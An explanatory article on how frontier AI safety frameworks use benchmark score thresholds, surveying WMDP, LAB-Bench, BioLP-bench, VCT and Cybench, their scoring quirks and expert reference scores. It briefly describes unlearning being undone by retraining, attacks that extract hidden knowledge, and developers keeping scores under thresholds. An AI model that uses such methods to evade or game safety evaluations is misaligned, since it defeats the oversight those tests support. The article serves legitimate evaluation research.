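# Benchmark Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

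## What a benchmark threshold does in a safety framework

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. A few developers use benchmark thresholds, which are capability thresholds stated as a score on a named benchmark. In the simplest case, the company may not release a model that scores above some number without stronger protection. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone with access can give to a model and mark in the same way. The ones used for thresholds are often hazard benchmarks, which serve as proxies for knowledge or skill useful in causing severe harm, such as troubleshooting work in a biology laboratory or breaking into a practice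 computer system.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Frameworks first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the large American developers, Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea among the 16.

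Each signatory promised to publish a framework that stated the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Companies could choose how to express them, with input from governments where appropriate, and they made quite different choices. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, had promoted the idea of such policies since 2023.

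Two legal texts now call for these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, presents it as the milder successor to a bill Newsom had vetoed the year before. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

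The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the present model has reached. Signatories also add a safety margin, partly because tests may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Neither the California provision on thresholds nor the European one names a benchmark or a score, though the European requirement that tiers be measurable favors using them.

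### From a feared harm to an action

A benchmark threshold depends on a chain of inference with five parts: a feared harm, a capability needed to cause it, a test that stands in for the capability, a score on the test, and an action.

AI developers identify the harm through threat modelling, a method they took from cybersecurity and national security work. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask where a model could help cause it, or start from a model's capability and ask how somebody might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. A finished scenario specifies who the attackers are, which tasks they would have to complete, and where they would need help.

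The developer derives a capability from the scenario. For biology, the large companies have nearly converged on the same one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared its members' frameworks and found slight variations on a single question: can the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources? Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model's help, beyond what other tools already allow.

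A company cannot responsibly measure that capability by giving the model to novices and waiting to see what they make, so it needs a proxy test. One common type of question describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks for the cause. A harmless equivalent would be a bread recipe with a proving time of five minutes instead of an hour, a note that the loaf came out flat, and four possible explanations. A model that picks the right explanation for most of a hundred real procedures understands fairly well why laboratory work fails, but it may not be able to coach a beginner through weeks of such work.

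The last two parts take less time. The developer chooses a number, runs the test, and does what it promised to do for a score above or below that number. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and values it because a company need not pay for heavy protection years before any model warrants it, and has less room to delay once a model does.

A low benchmark score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, provided the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies whose models trail the leading ones, calls for test tasks that seem prerequisite to the dangerous capability and that the model robustly fails. If anyone who makes a weapon must be able to troubleshoot a procedure,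 then a model that cannot troubleshoot cannot guide a novice through the project. But a model may troubleshoot very well and still lack something else the project needs.

The gap between a capability and an actual harm is easier to see with a little arithmetic. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

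where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. If an attack has several stages and all of them must work, P is the product of the stages' probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. Take an invented attack with four stages at 0.5 each. P is about 6%. A model that raises one stage to 0.9 brings P to about 11%, a considerable change. Now let one of the other stages stand at 0.01, because the materials are very hard to get. The same model, with the same score on the same test, moves P from 0.125% to 0.225%. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief makes the practical version of this point: information alone does not give anyone a wet laboratory or dangerous materials. How much a given score matters depends on quantities that the benchmark does not touch.

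### Three uses of a score

Developers use benchmark scores to rule out a danger, trigger further work, and check safeguards. The same set of questions can serve more than one of these purposes, which often causes confusion.

A rule-out threshold is a benchmark score below which a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose trained biologists get about 80% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and a company reasons that a model scoring under 40% could hardly guide a novice through dangerous work. Its new model gets 31%, so the company concludes that the model lacks the capability and releases it with ordinary safeguards. If the model had scored 45%, the company would have learned very little about danger and would only have lost its easiest argument for safety. G42's framework uses a comparative version of this reasoning. If another organisation's model has been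 evaluated and is definitely below a capability threshold, and G42's own model does worse on the relevant open benchmarks, G42 presumes that its model is also below the threshold. METR's template has a similar device called "early warning thresholds".

A benchmark score can serve as a trigger for an obligation. For example, a company might promise that once a model solves half of a set of programming problems, specialists will fully study the model's hacking ability before the company trains anything larger. The company doesn't have to believe the model is dangerous, since it only promised to investigate further. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, made a similar commitment based on 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test. Once a model reaches that score, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial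 further development or public release. If the evaluations are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. Other companies could require safeguards as soon as a model reaches a given score, without further testing.

The same benchmark threshold can be used to rule out risk and to trigger further evaluation. In METR's template, a company treats its model as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as the model stays below every listed score and has not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of those conditions fails, thorough evaluations begin.

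Checking safeguards is different because the company tests the safeguarded model, with refusals and filters active as they would be for users. Say a company writes 500 requests that its model should decline, and commits to release only if the model answers fewer than ten. The model answers six, so the release goes ahead. xAI's framework has a criterion of this form, a ceiling of one answer in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries. Its test set also includes benign queries, presumably because a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect result even though it couldn't help a biology student.

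A company that mixes up the two conditions can badly misjudge what its model can do. When a threshold is used to rule out a capability or trigger further action, testers want the highest score they can get, so they use a version of the model that rarely or never refuses. METR quotes commitments to this effect from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A safeguarded model that scores 25% on a four-option hazard test might lack knowledge of biology, or it might have extensive knowledge but be refusing to answer. Only the first explanation would support a claim that the capability is absent. The Frontier Model Forum uses separate terms for the corresponding decisions. An "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company deployed the model without further safeguards, and an "acceptable deployment threshold" determines whether the company may deploy a model with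 those abilities once safeguards are in place.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in scores

The best-known frameworks define their capability thresholds in prose. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set its threshold by whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind looks for uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". All three companies run benchmarks, but they use the scores to inform a broader judgement rather than to define the threshold.

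Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of how to assess these risks is still developing. That is a reasonable argument, but the Forum's biosafety brief concedes that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous, so each developer must judge for itself how much uplift is too much, and comparing companies becomes difficult.

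Anterola and colleagues compare how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic address cybersecurity, and the wordings differ widely. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably hardened target, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a matter for investigation but had not yet set a threshold, and it dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026.

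Of the twelve policies METR compares, nine have capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the exceptions. METR names xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, "unlike most others", but even these two use numbers for limited purposes. Magic's 50% is a trigger on a test of ordinary programming, and the company describes the dangers themselves in words. One of them is a tenfold fall in the cost, to an expert attacker, of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. The xAI thresholds that METR quotes are limits on how a model behaves when it is released to users. The template for trailing companies comes closer to a pure benchmark threshold, with blanks for maximum scores on named tests of biology, hacking and AI research skill.

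### The case for numbers and the case against

The main appeal of a numerical threshold is that a company can set it before testing, when nobody knows whether it will be inconvenient. Once the results are in, the company may have a finished model, a launch date and competitors, which give it reasons to interpret a phrase like "meaningful assistance" in its own favor. A published score leaves less room for interpretation, and outsiders can see if the company changes it.

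Question-and-answer benchmarks also cost little to run because they need no volunteers or laboratory, so a developer can repeat them on successive versions of a model during training. A few such tests may be all the assessment that makes sense for a small company well behind the leaders, and METR designed its template for that situation.

Then there is verification. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and often rely on internal tests, which leaves third parties unable to establish whether a model has crossed a line. They fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with vague or unverifiable conditions puts pressure on stricter rivals to match it. With a public test and a published score, anybody with access to the model can at least repeat the measurement. (Refusals get in the way if outsiders can reach only the safeguarded version.)

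The argument against benchmark thresholds is that benchmarks are proxies. METR's own template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". A model can cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous. Its training data may have contained the test questions, or it may have improved at recalling facts when an attacker's real obstacle is manual skill. A model can also score below the threshold and still be dangerous if the testers prompted it poorly or the threat depends on an ability the test doesn't measure. A developer that knows the threshold also has an incentive to keep its models' scores below it.

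The debate over benchmark thresholds resembles an older one over training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Regulators have used compute as a threshold because it is simple to count. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts valued it because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, while others objected that developers can game it and that it can quickly become ineffective. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. A benchmark score is a more direct measure because it records something the model did, but the same objections apply to it, though less strongly.

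A threshold stated in words still relies on proxies. A company that asks whether its model gives novices "meaningful" help must answer from tests, expert probing and trials with volunteers, none of which measures real-world help directly. A worded threshold lets the company weigh these kinds of evidence together, which is useful because, according to the Forum's biosafety brief, a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed the line. But the company no longer commits to an interpretation before it knows the results. Whether a worded threshold is better than a numerical one depends largely on how closely scores on particular tests track the ability that people fear, and on how much one trusts the company to read mixed evidence against its own commercial interest.

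## Choosing the benchmarks: what WMDP, LAB-Bench and Cybench measure

The first draft of xAI's Risk Management Framework named five benchmarks the company was considering for its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks: WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and Cybench. They range from factual quizzes to hacking exercises. All five are scored as percentages, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, a model that guesses at random answers a quarter of WMDP's questions correctly but solves almost none of Cybench's tasks.

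| Test | What the model does | Size | Form of answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Recalls facts about biology, chemistry and hacking | 3,668 questions | One of four options | 25% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairs a faulty laboratory protocol | One of eight categories in a set of 2,457 questions | One of several options | Depends on the number of options |
| BioLP-bench | Finds the mistake that ruins a protocol | Protocols from 11 techniques | Free text | Near 0 |
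| VCT | Troubleshoots practical virology, often from an image | 322 questions at release, 279 in the 2026 version | Every true statement from a list of four to ten | About 0.1% to 6%, depending on the question |
| Cybench | Breaks into practice systems with tools | 40 tasks | A secret string | 0 |

### Recalling facts: WMDP

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they built it because existing tests for dangerous knowledge were private and covered only a few scenarios, so outside researchers could not repeat them or use them to develop protections. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and about twenty other institutions, and spent more than $200,000 on the questions.

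WMDP's questions are based on threat models. The biology model covers an attack from the first plan through designing, building and testing an agent. The chemistry model runs from buying materials to using the finished weapon. The cybersecurity model divides an attack into four stages, and the questions focus on the second, in which the attacker finds a weakness and prepares to exploit it, because that stage usually takes the most skill. Academics and consultants wrote questions about what an attacker would have to learn along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

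A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that precedes hazardous information, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the full set against US export controls.

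The team removed 122 biology questions in this screening because it judged them too sensitive, and kept them as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a proxy for more hazardous knowledge, though both models had modest capabilities even by the standards of early 2024.

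The published WMDP set has 3,668 questions. *RippleBench* (2025), which builds a larger test from the biology part, counts 1,273 in WMDP-Bio, leaving 2,395 for WMDP-Chem and WMDP-Cyber together. The Center for AI Safety's web announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157. The set presumably shrank after its first release, so anyone comparing an old WMDP score with a new one should check which version each tester used.

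Li and colleagues tested models zero-shot, giving them each question without worked examples. They took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than asking for a written one. A model tested this way cannot refuse or write out its reasoning.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right sequence, so WMDP works much better as a rule-out threshold than as a test for danger. They also say that the questions on building an agent mostly cover information a low-skilled person can readily find through routine online sources, a limit that receives less attention. A model that answers these questions may therefore provide little uplift over a search engine.

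### One test for measuring knowledge and for removing it

Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to measure unlearning, the deliberate removal of some body of knowledge from a trained model. A clever prompt may extract dangerous knowledge from a model that normally refuses to share it, but not once that knowledge has been removed.

CUT, an unlearning method from the WMDP paper, pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice and penalises any change in its activity on ordinary text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, and on WMDP-Cyber from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also removed much of what the model knew about introductory virology and computer security.

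This double purpose makes it harder to set a threshold on WMDP, since a model can score 30% either because it never learned the material or because its developer removed it. The difference hardly matters to a user of the finished product if the removal worked. Li and colleagues tested whether it had. They trained simple classifiers to find the answers in the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. However, the attack used only one prompt from each of two subjects, and they did not try retraining the model on hazardous text, which anyone who can download a model's weights can do.

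A framework that uses WMDP should therefore specify whether the threshold applies before unlearning, when the score measures a capability, or after it, when the score measures a safeguard. A developer who judges each round of unlearning by its effect on WMDP will tend to keep the changes that lower the score, and the lower score may overstate how much hazardous knowledge those changes removed. Li and colleagues tried to prevent the most direct form of this problem by assuming that the person doing the unlearning has no access to the questions.

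The WMDP paper leaves chemistry out of its unlearning experiments, citing doubt that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities, but it describes WMDP-Chem as useful for measurement. The table of possible thresholds in xAI's draft has rows for WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber but none for WMDP-Chem.

### Finding the error in a protocol

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) goes a step beyond testing factual knowledge of a procedure, towards testing whether a model can see why it failed. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* announcement presents the benchmark as a way to measure progress towards AI that can do scientific research, and it was not designed with weapons in mind. Its 2,457 questions are all multiple-choice and fall into eight categories, including searching the literature, looking things up in databases, reading figures and tables, and manipulating biological sequences.

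Most of LAB-Bench has only a loose connection with misuse, but one category, ProtocolQA, has attracted safety teams. Each question gives the model a published laboratory protocol, altered so that it would go wrong, and the model must say how to repair it to get the intended result. A kitchen equivalent would be working out that a loaf is flat because the recipe's proving time was changed to five minutes. To answer a ProtocolQA question, the model has to connect a symptom with a step that may be several paragraphs earlier, which it can't do by reciting definitions.

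In the original ProtocolQA, however, the model still picks the repair from a list. Someone helping a struggling beginner has no list, and recognising the right repair is much easier than thinking of it. OpenAI therefore rewrote the test as open-ended questions, which require the model to produce the repair itself. It used this version in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper on what attackers could do with a downloadable model. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so a threshold set for one doesn't carry over to the other.

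BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, has been open-ended from the beginning. He gave each protocol one mistake that would make the experiment fail, which the model has to find, and several harmless changes as decoys. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), in which Meta assesses one of its programming models, lists 11 techniques covered by the test, from copying DNA to transferring genes into cells. By the usual formula, the error margins in Meta's results imply 750 to 800 graded answers per model, though these may include repeated attempts at fewer protocols.

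Because the answers are free text, another language model scores them. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by Shanghai AI Lab, this scorer compares the answer with the relevant passage in both the original protocol and the altered one. That makes scoring fairly mechanical, but a scorer that is too strict or too generous will shift every result, and using different scorers for two models could make them appear to differ in ability.

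The meaning of a benchmark score depends heavily on the test's format, and even developers get the format wrong. xAI's draft correctly describes BioLP-bench as open-ended in its text but calls it multiple-choice in its table, beside an example threshold of 20%. Scoring 20% on an open-ended test takes real ability, whereas a model would score below 20% on a test with four options only if it did worse than chance.

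Two tests of protocol troubleshooting may rank models in roughly the same order but show very different gaps between them. Ivanov compares an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on his own test, with GPT-4o, which scored 53% and 17%. GPT-4o led by only five points on ProtocolQA but scored more than twice as high on Ivanov's test. He concludes that the tests might not measure what people think they measure, and says that nobody knows the cause. Some of the difference probably comes from the format, because models can gain points by guessing from a list of options but not when they answer in free text. I would not attribute all of it to the format, however, and a developer who used only ProtocolQA would have judged these two models nearly equal.

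### Tacit laboratory knowledge

Written protocols leave out much of what makes laboratory work succeed. People learn how hard to shake a tube, or what a healthy cell culture looks like, by working beside someone who already knows. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that this knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and that the group built the VCT to measure it. SecureBio developed the test with the Center for AI Safety and 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

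The first version of VCT had 322 questions. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong. The virologists focused on methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse. They left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small part of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include.

The VCT's recommended format is multiple-response. The model sees a list of statements and must mark every true one and no false one. There is no partial credit, so a model that judges five of six statements correctly scores nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the test to a new language model, reports four to ten statements per question. If any combination of statements could be correct, a random guess has a one in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a one in 1,024 chance with ten.

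This rule heavily penalizes partial knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would get 66% of the four-statement questions right, 53% of those with six, and 35% of those with ten. A model that knows 90% of the material can therefore get a score that would look like a failing grade on a school exam. Experts' scores on the VCT look low for the same reason.

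By July 2026, VCT had a second version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The Beam evaluation used only the other 107, and its report warns against treating the result as a score on the whole benchmark. A framework that names "VCT" and a percentage, but no version or subset, lets its developer choose which version or subset to use.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench with a similar aim. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had personally used, substantially changing several steps if the procedure came from a publication, so a model can't have read the source of a question online. They then wrote three questions on each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a tissue sample the wrong way, and describing the failed result. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contrasts the test with ProtocolQA, whose procedures are published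 and well known.

All these tests measure only whether a model could give useful advice. A model that can identify that a sample looks wrong because someone shook it too hard could explain this to a beginner. It would take experiments with people to find out whether the beginner would send the right photograph, understand the reply and then do better.

### Acting with tools: Cybench

Hacking happens on a computer, so evaluators can have a model hack a system instead of asking it to describe how. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The Stanford team wanted professional-level tasks that anyone could run, because earlier public sets came from high-school and university contests, and the harder sets used by governments and companies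 were not public.

The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. For each one, the model receives a description, some files and control of a Linux machine. It writes a command, the machine runs it, the output goes into the model's memory, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. Software called a scaffold manages this cycle. In many tasks, the real flag is on a separate server and the model's own files contain only a dummy copy, so the model has to break into the server to get the real one.

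A model scores 1 on a task if it retrieves the flag and 0 otherwise. It has almost no chance of guessing the flag, and it gets no credit for coming close. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each task into subtasks, short questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the mistake. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five subtasks correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. This gave it 80% on subtasks and a score of 1 on the task with guidance. Both scores depend on that guidance, and only the unguided score resembles what an attacker would get from a model without expert help.

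Cybench's most original feature is its measure of a task's difficulty, the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve the task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the paper's 2024 experiments, most attempts by models succeeded on tasks with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less, and no unguided attempt succeeded on a task with a longer one. This sharp break suggests that first-solve time also tracks difficulty for models.

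First-solve time also shows differences in difficulty that a percentage hides. Two models may each solve 12 of the 40 tasks, but one may solve only the 12 easiest while the other solves a task that no human team finished in under a day. The Cybench leaderboard therefore lists the hardest task each model has solved beside its overall success rate. But first-solve times describe only the fastest team in a strong field, and a challenge may have gone unsolved for hours partly because the teams were working on others.

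Competition tasks are simpler than real attacks. Each one usually tests a single skill, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together. The player also knows that a weakness exists. Nobody is watching the system for intruders, and there is no penalty for a failed attempt that would alert defenders.

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models answer with some randomness, so the same model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. One of the two main ways evaluators deal with this is to report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. xAI's draft gives a pass@10 figure for Cybench, which would overstate the model's success rate on a single run.

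Pass@k is a reasonable choice for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it did not. It would make little sense on a multiple-choice test, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, and the user cannot tell which guess was right.

Consensus@k suits questions of that kind better. The evaluator collects k answers and counts only the most frequent one. This helps a model whose errors are scattered. If it gives the right option 40% of the time and each of the three others 20%, the right one will usually win when k is large enough. But if it gives one wrong option 50% of the time, increasing k makes that option more likely to win.

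### Shortcuts, faulty items and leaks

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone, without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, against the 25% expected if length were uninformative. Options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when given only the options.

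*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies whether filtering hazardous text out of training data makes open models safer, carried this further. The study required a test on which scores would fall when the knowledge was really gone. *Deep Ignorance* gave three models the WMDP-Bio answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 31.8%. Chance cannot explain that, because uninformed guesses would be right only a quarter of the time, even if the three models always guessed alike. The other 868 questions became a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

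A model that correctly answers those 405 items from the options alone and guesses at the rest would score about 49%, so passing a threshold in the bottom half of the scale is very weak evidence that a model knows biology.

Some of the 405 may be good questions, though. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, a model sees only the answer choices plastic plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It may use its knowledge to infer that the missing question is about recycling, and choose the can. *BenchMarker* therefore also asks models to reconstruct the question, and counts an item as faulty only if they choose the right answer but reconstruct the wrong question. By that stricter standard, 405 probably overstates the number of faulty items.

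Publishing a benchmark can also give models access to its answers. WMDP's questions are public, and so are Cybench's code and data, including a solution script for every task. Zhang and colleagues chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that most models of the day would not have seen many of the tasks in training, and nearly half the tasks appeared after December 2023. Those dates no longer offer that protection for models trained on more recent web pages. A model with a browser can also look up answers during the test, so OpenAI blocks access to sites such as protocols.io when it runs ProtocolQA.

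Shortcuts and leaks both push scores up. This is the safer direction of error for a rule-out threshold, because inflated scores may stop a developer from clearing a harmless model but will not lead it to clear a dangerous one. Faulty answer keys and unsolvable tasks push scores down, which can produce false reassurance. Cybench's solution scripts are worth their leakage risk partly because they prove that each task can be solved, and an automatic check confirms that each task's server is running. An over-strict scorer on BioLP-bench would also push scores down, making a capable model look ignorant.

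### Cheap knowledge tests and costly agent tests

WMDP needs one short answer per question and no human marker, so a company can run it on every version of a model. Each Cybench attempt needs a working machine, sometimes several servers, and many rounds of commands. Ten attempts at each of its 40 tasks take 400 runs, and the resulting score is still coarse. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and if the 40 tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with a little over 1 point for a score of 65% on WMDP-Bio.

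Agent test results also depend more on the skill of the people running the tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved and GPT-4o got worse. A low Cybench score may therefore reflect a scaffold that did not suit the model, so a developer who wants to rule out hacking ability has to try several scaffolds.

Cheap knowledge tests may still be enough for companies well behind the leaders, but leading models now pass them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* finds signs that WMDP-Bio no longer registers improvements, and observes that most biology benchmarks measure what models know rather than what they can do. A framework for leading models needs more expensive tests of what they can do if its thresholds are to distinguish between them. Cybersecurity has such tests, and they can run on a rented server. Biology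 has no equivalent, so a framework writer must choose between a troubleshooting test, which measures only the advice a model gives, and a supervised laboratory study with volunteers, which no company could repeat for every new model.

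## Collecting reference scores from experts and earlier models

Developers interpret a model's benchmark score by comparing it with reference scores, which are the results of human experts or an earlier model on the same test. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the VCT, for example, so a model that scores 30% has outperformed them even though its score looks poor. An earlier model's score supports the argument that a new model should not add risk if it is weaker than one already in public use that has done no serious harm.

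### What an expert score supports

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk in a "bottleneck assessment", which tests for a specific ability that attackers currently lack. If a novice working with the model still performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption could be wrong for an attacker who has time to fail repeatedly.

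A benchmark compares the expert with the model alone, rather than with a novice using the model, who may ask the wrong question or misread the answer. An expert score is therefore more useful for ruling out danger from a weak model than for showing that a strong one is dangerous.

Comparison with experts mostly no longer provides this kind of reassurance about leading models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compared 27 models with published expert scores and found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virologists on the text-only part of the VCT.

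Cybench has no equivalent percentage for people, only the times of the fastest teams. UK AISI rates hacking tasks by the experience a person would normally need to complete them. In 2023 models were completing apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically need ten years or more. This method doesn't require recruiting professionals to sit a whole test, but its accuracy depends on the judgement of whoever rates the tasks.

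### Relative capability assessment

A developer whose model is less capable than the leading models can skip the comparison with experts. It can instead compare its model with an already evaluated one and infer the new model's risk from the old one's, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The Forum accepts this argument in two cases. The new model needs no safeguards if it is broadly less capable than a model already judged safe without them. If it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards have made safe, the developer can treat it as safe with similar safeguards.

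The version a developer relies on matters a great deal. OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights, so it could filter requests and close accounts. A company that matches GPT-4's scores but offers its model for download cannot claim the same protection. People who download the model may also be able to remove safeguards built into it. Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, an open model, and found that further training restored its score on WMDP-Cyber.

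For these comparisons, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with broader ability, still separate strong models from weak ones, and give stable results when prompt wording changes. It lists LAB-Bench and WMDP, along with general tests such as MMLU, which can show a jump in ability that a specialised test misses.

A new model that scores higher than its reference model does not always need a full investigation. If both models are far from the level of concern, the Forum considers a modest gain acceptable, since even a large measurement error would not bring the new model near that level. When the models are closer to it, a gain of a few points on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability. Developers may therefore decide in advance that a certain amount of improvement or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model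 seems to be from the level of concern.

A lower score is also not always enough to rule out added risk. A model might do worse than its predecessor on written questions but be able to follow live video of an experiment. The old benchmarks would not measure such a new ability, so the Forum wants specialists to consider whether it changes what an attacker could do.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The first two had been public for months, so the institutes had some idea of the real-world effects of models at that level.

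The institutes tuned their prompts and tools mainly for the two Claude models. This made them less likely to miss a dangerous advance in the newer one, but it could also create differences between models that were unrelated to ability. They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, although a user with a fixed budget could run a cheap model many more times than an expensive one. The report warns that its results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

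### The reference scores in use

xAI's draft framework prints at least one reference score beside each of its example thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Shanghai AI Lab uses expert scores for two parts of WMDP.

| Test | Reference score | Whose score | Used by | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 79% | Human experts | xAI | LAB-Bench's own baseline |
| BioLP-bench | 38.4% | Average expert | xAI | Ivanov's own baseline |
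| VCT, multiple-response | 22.1% | Average virologist, in their own subfield | xAI | VCT's own baseline |
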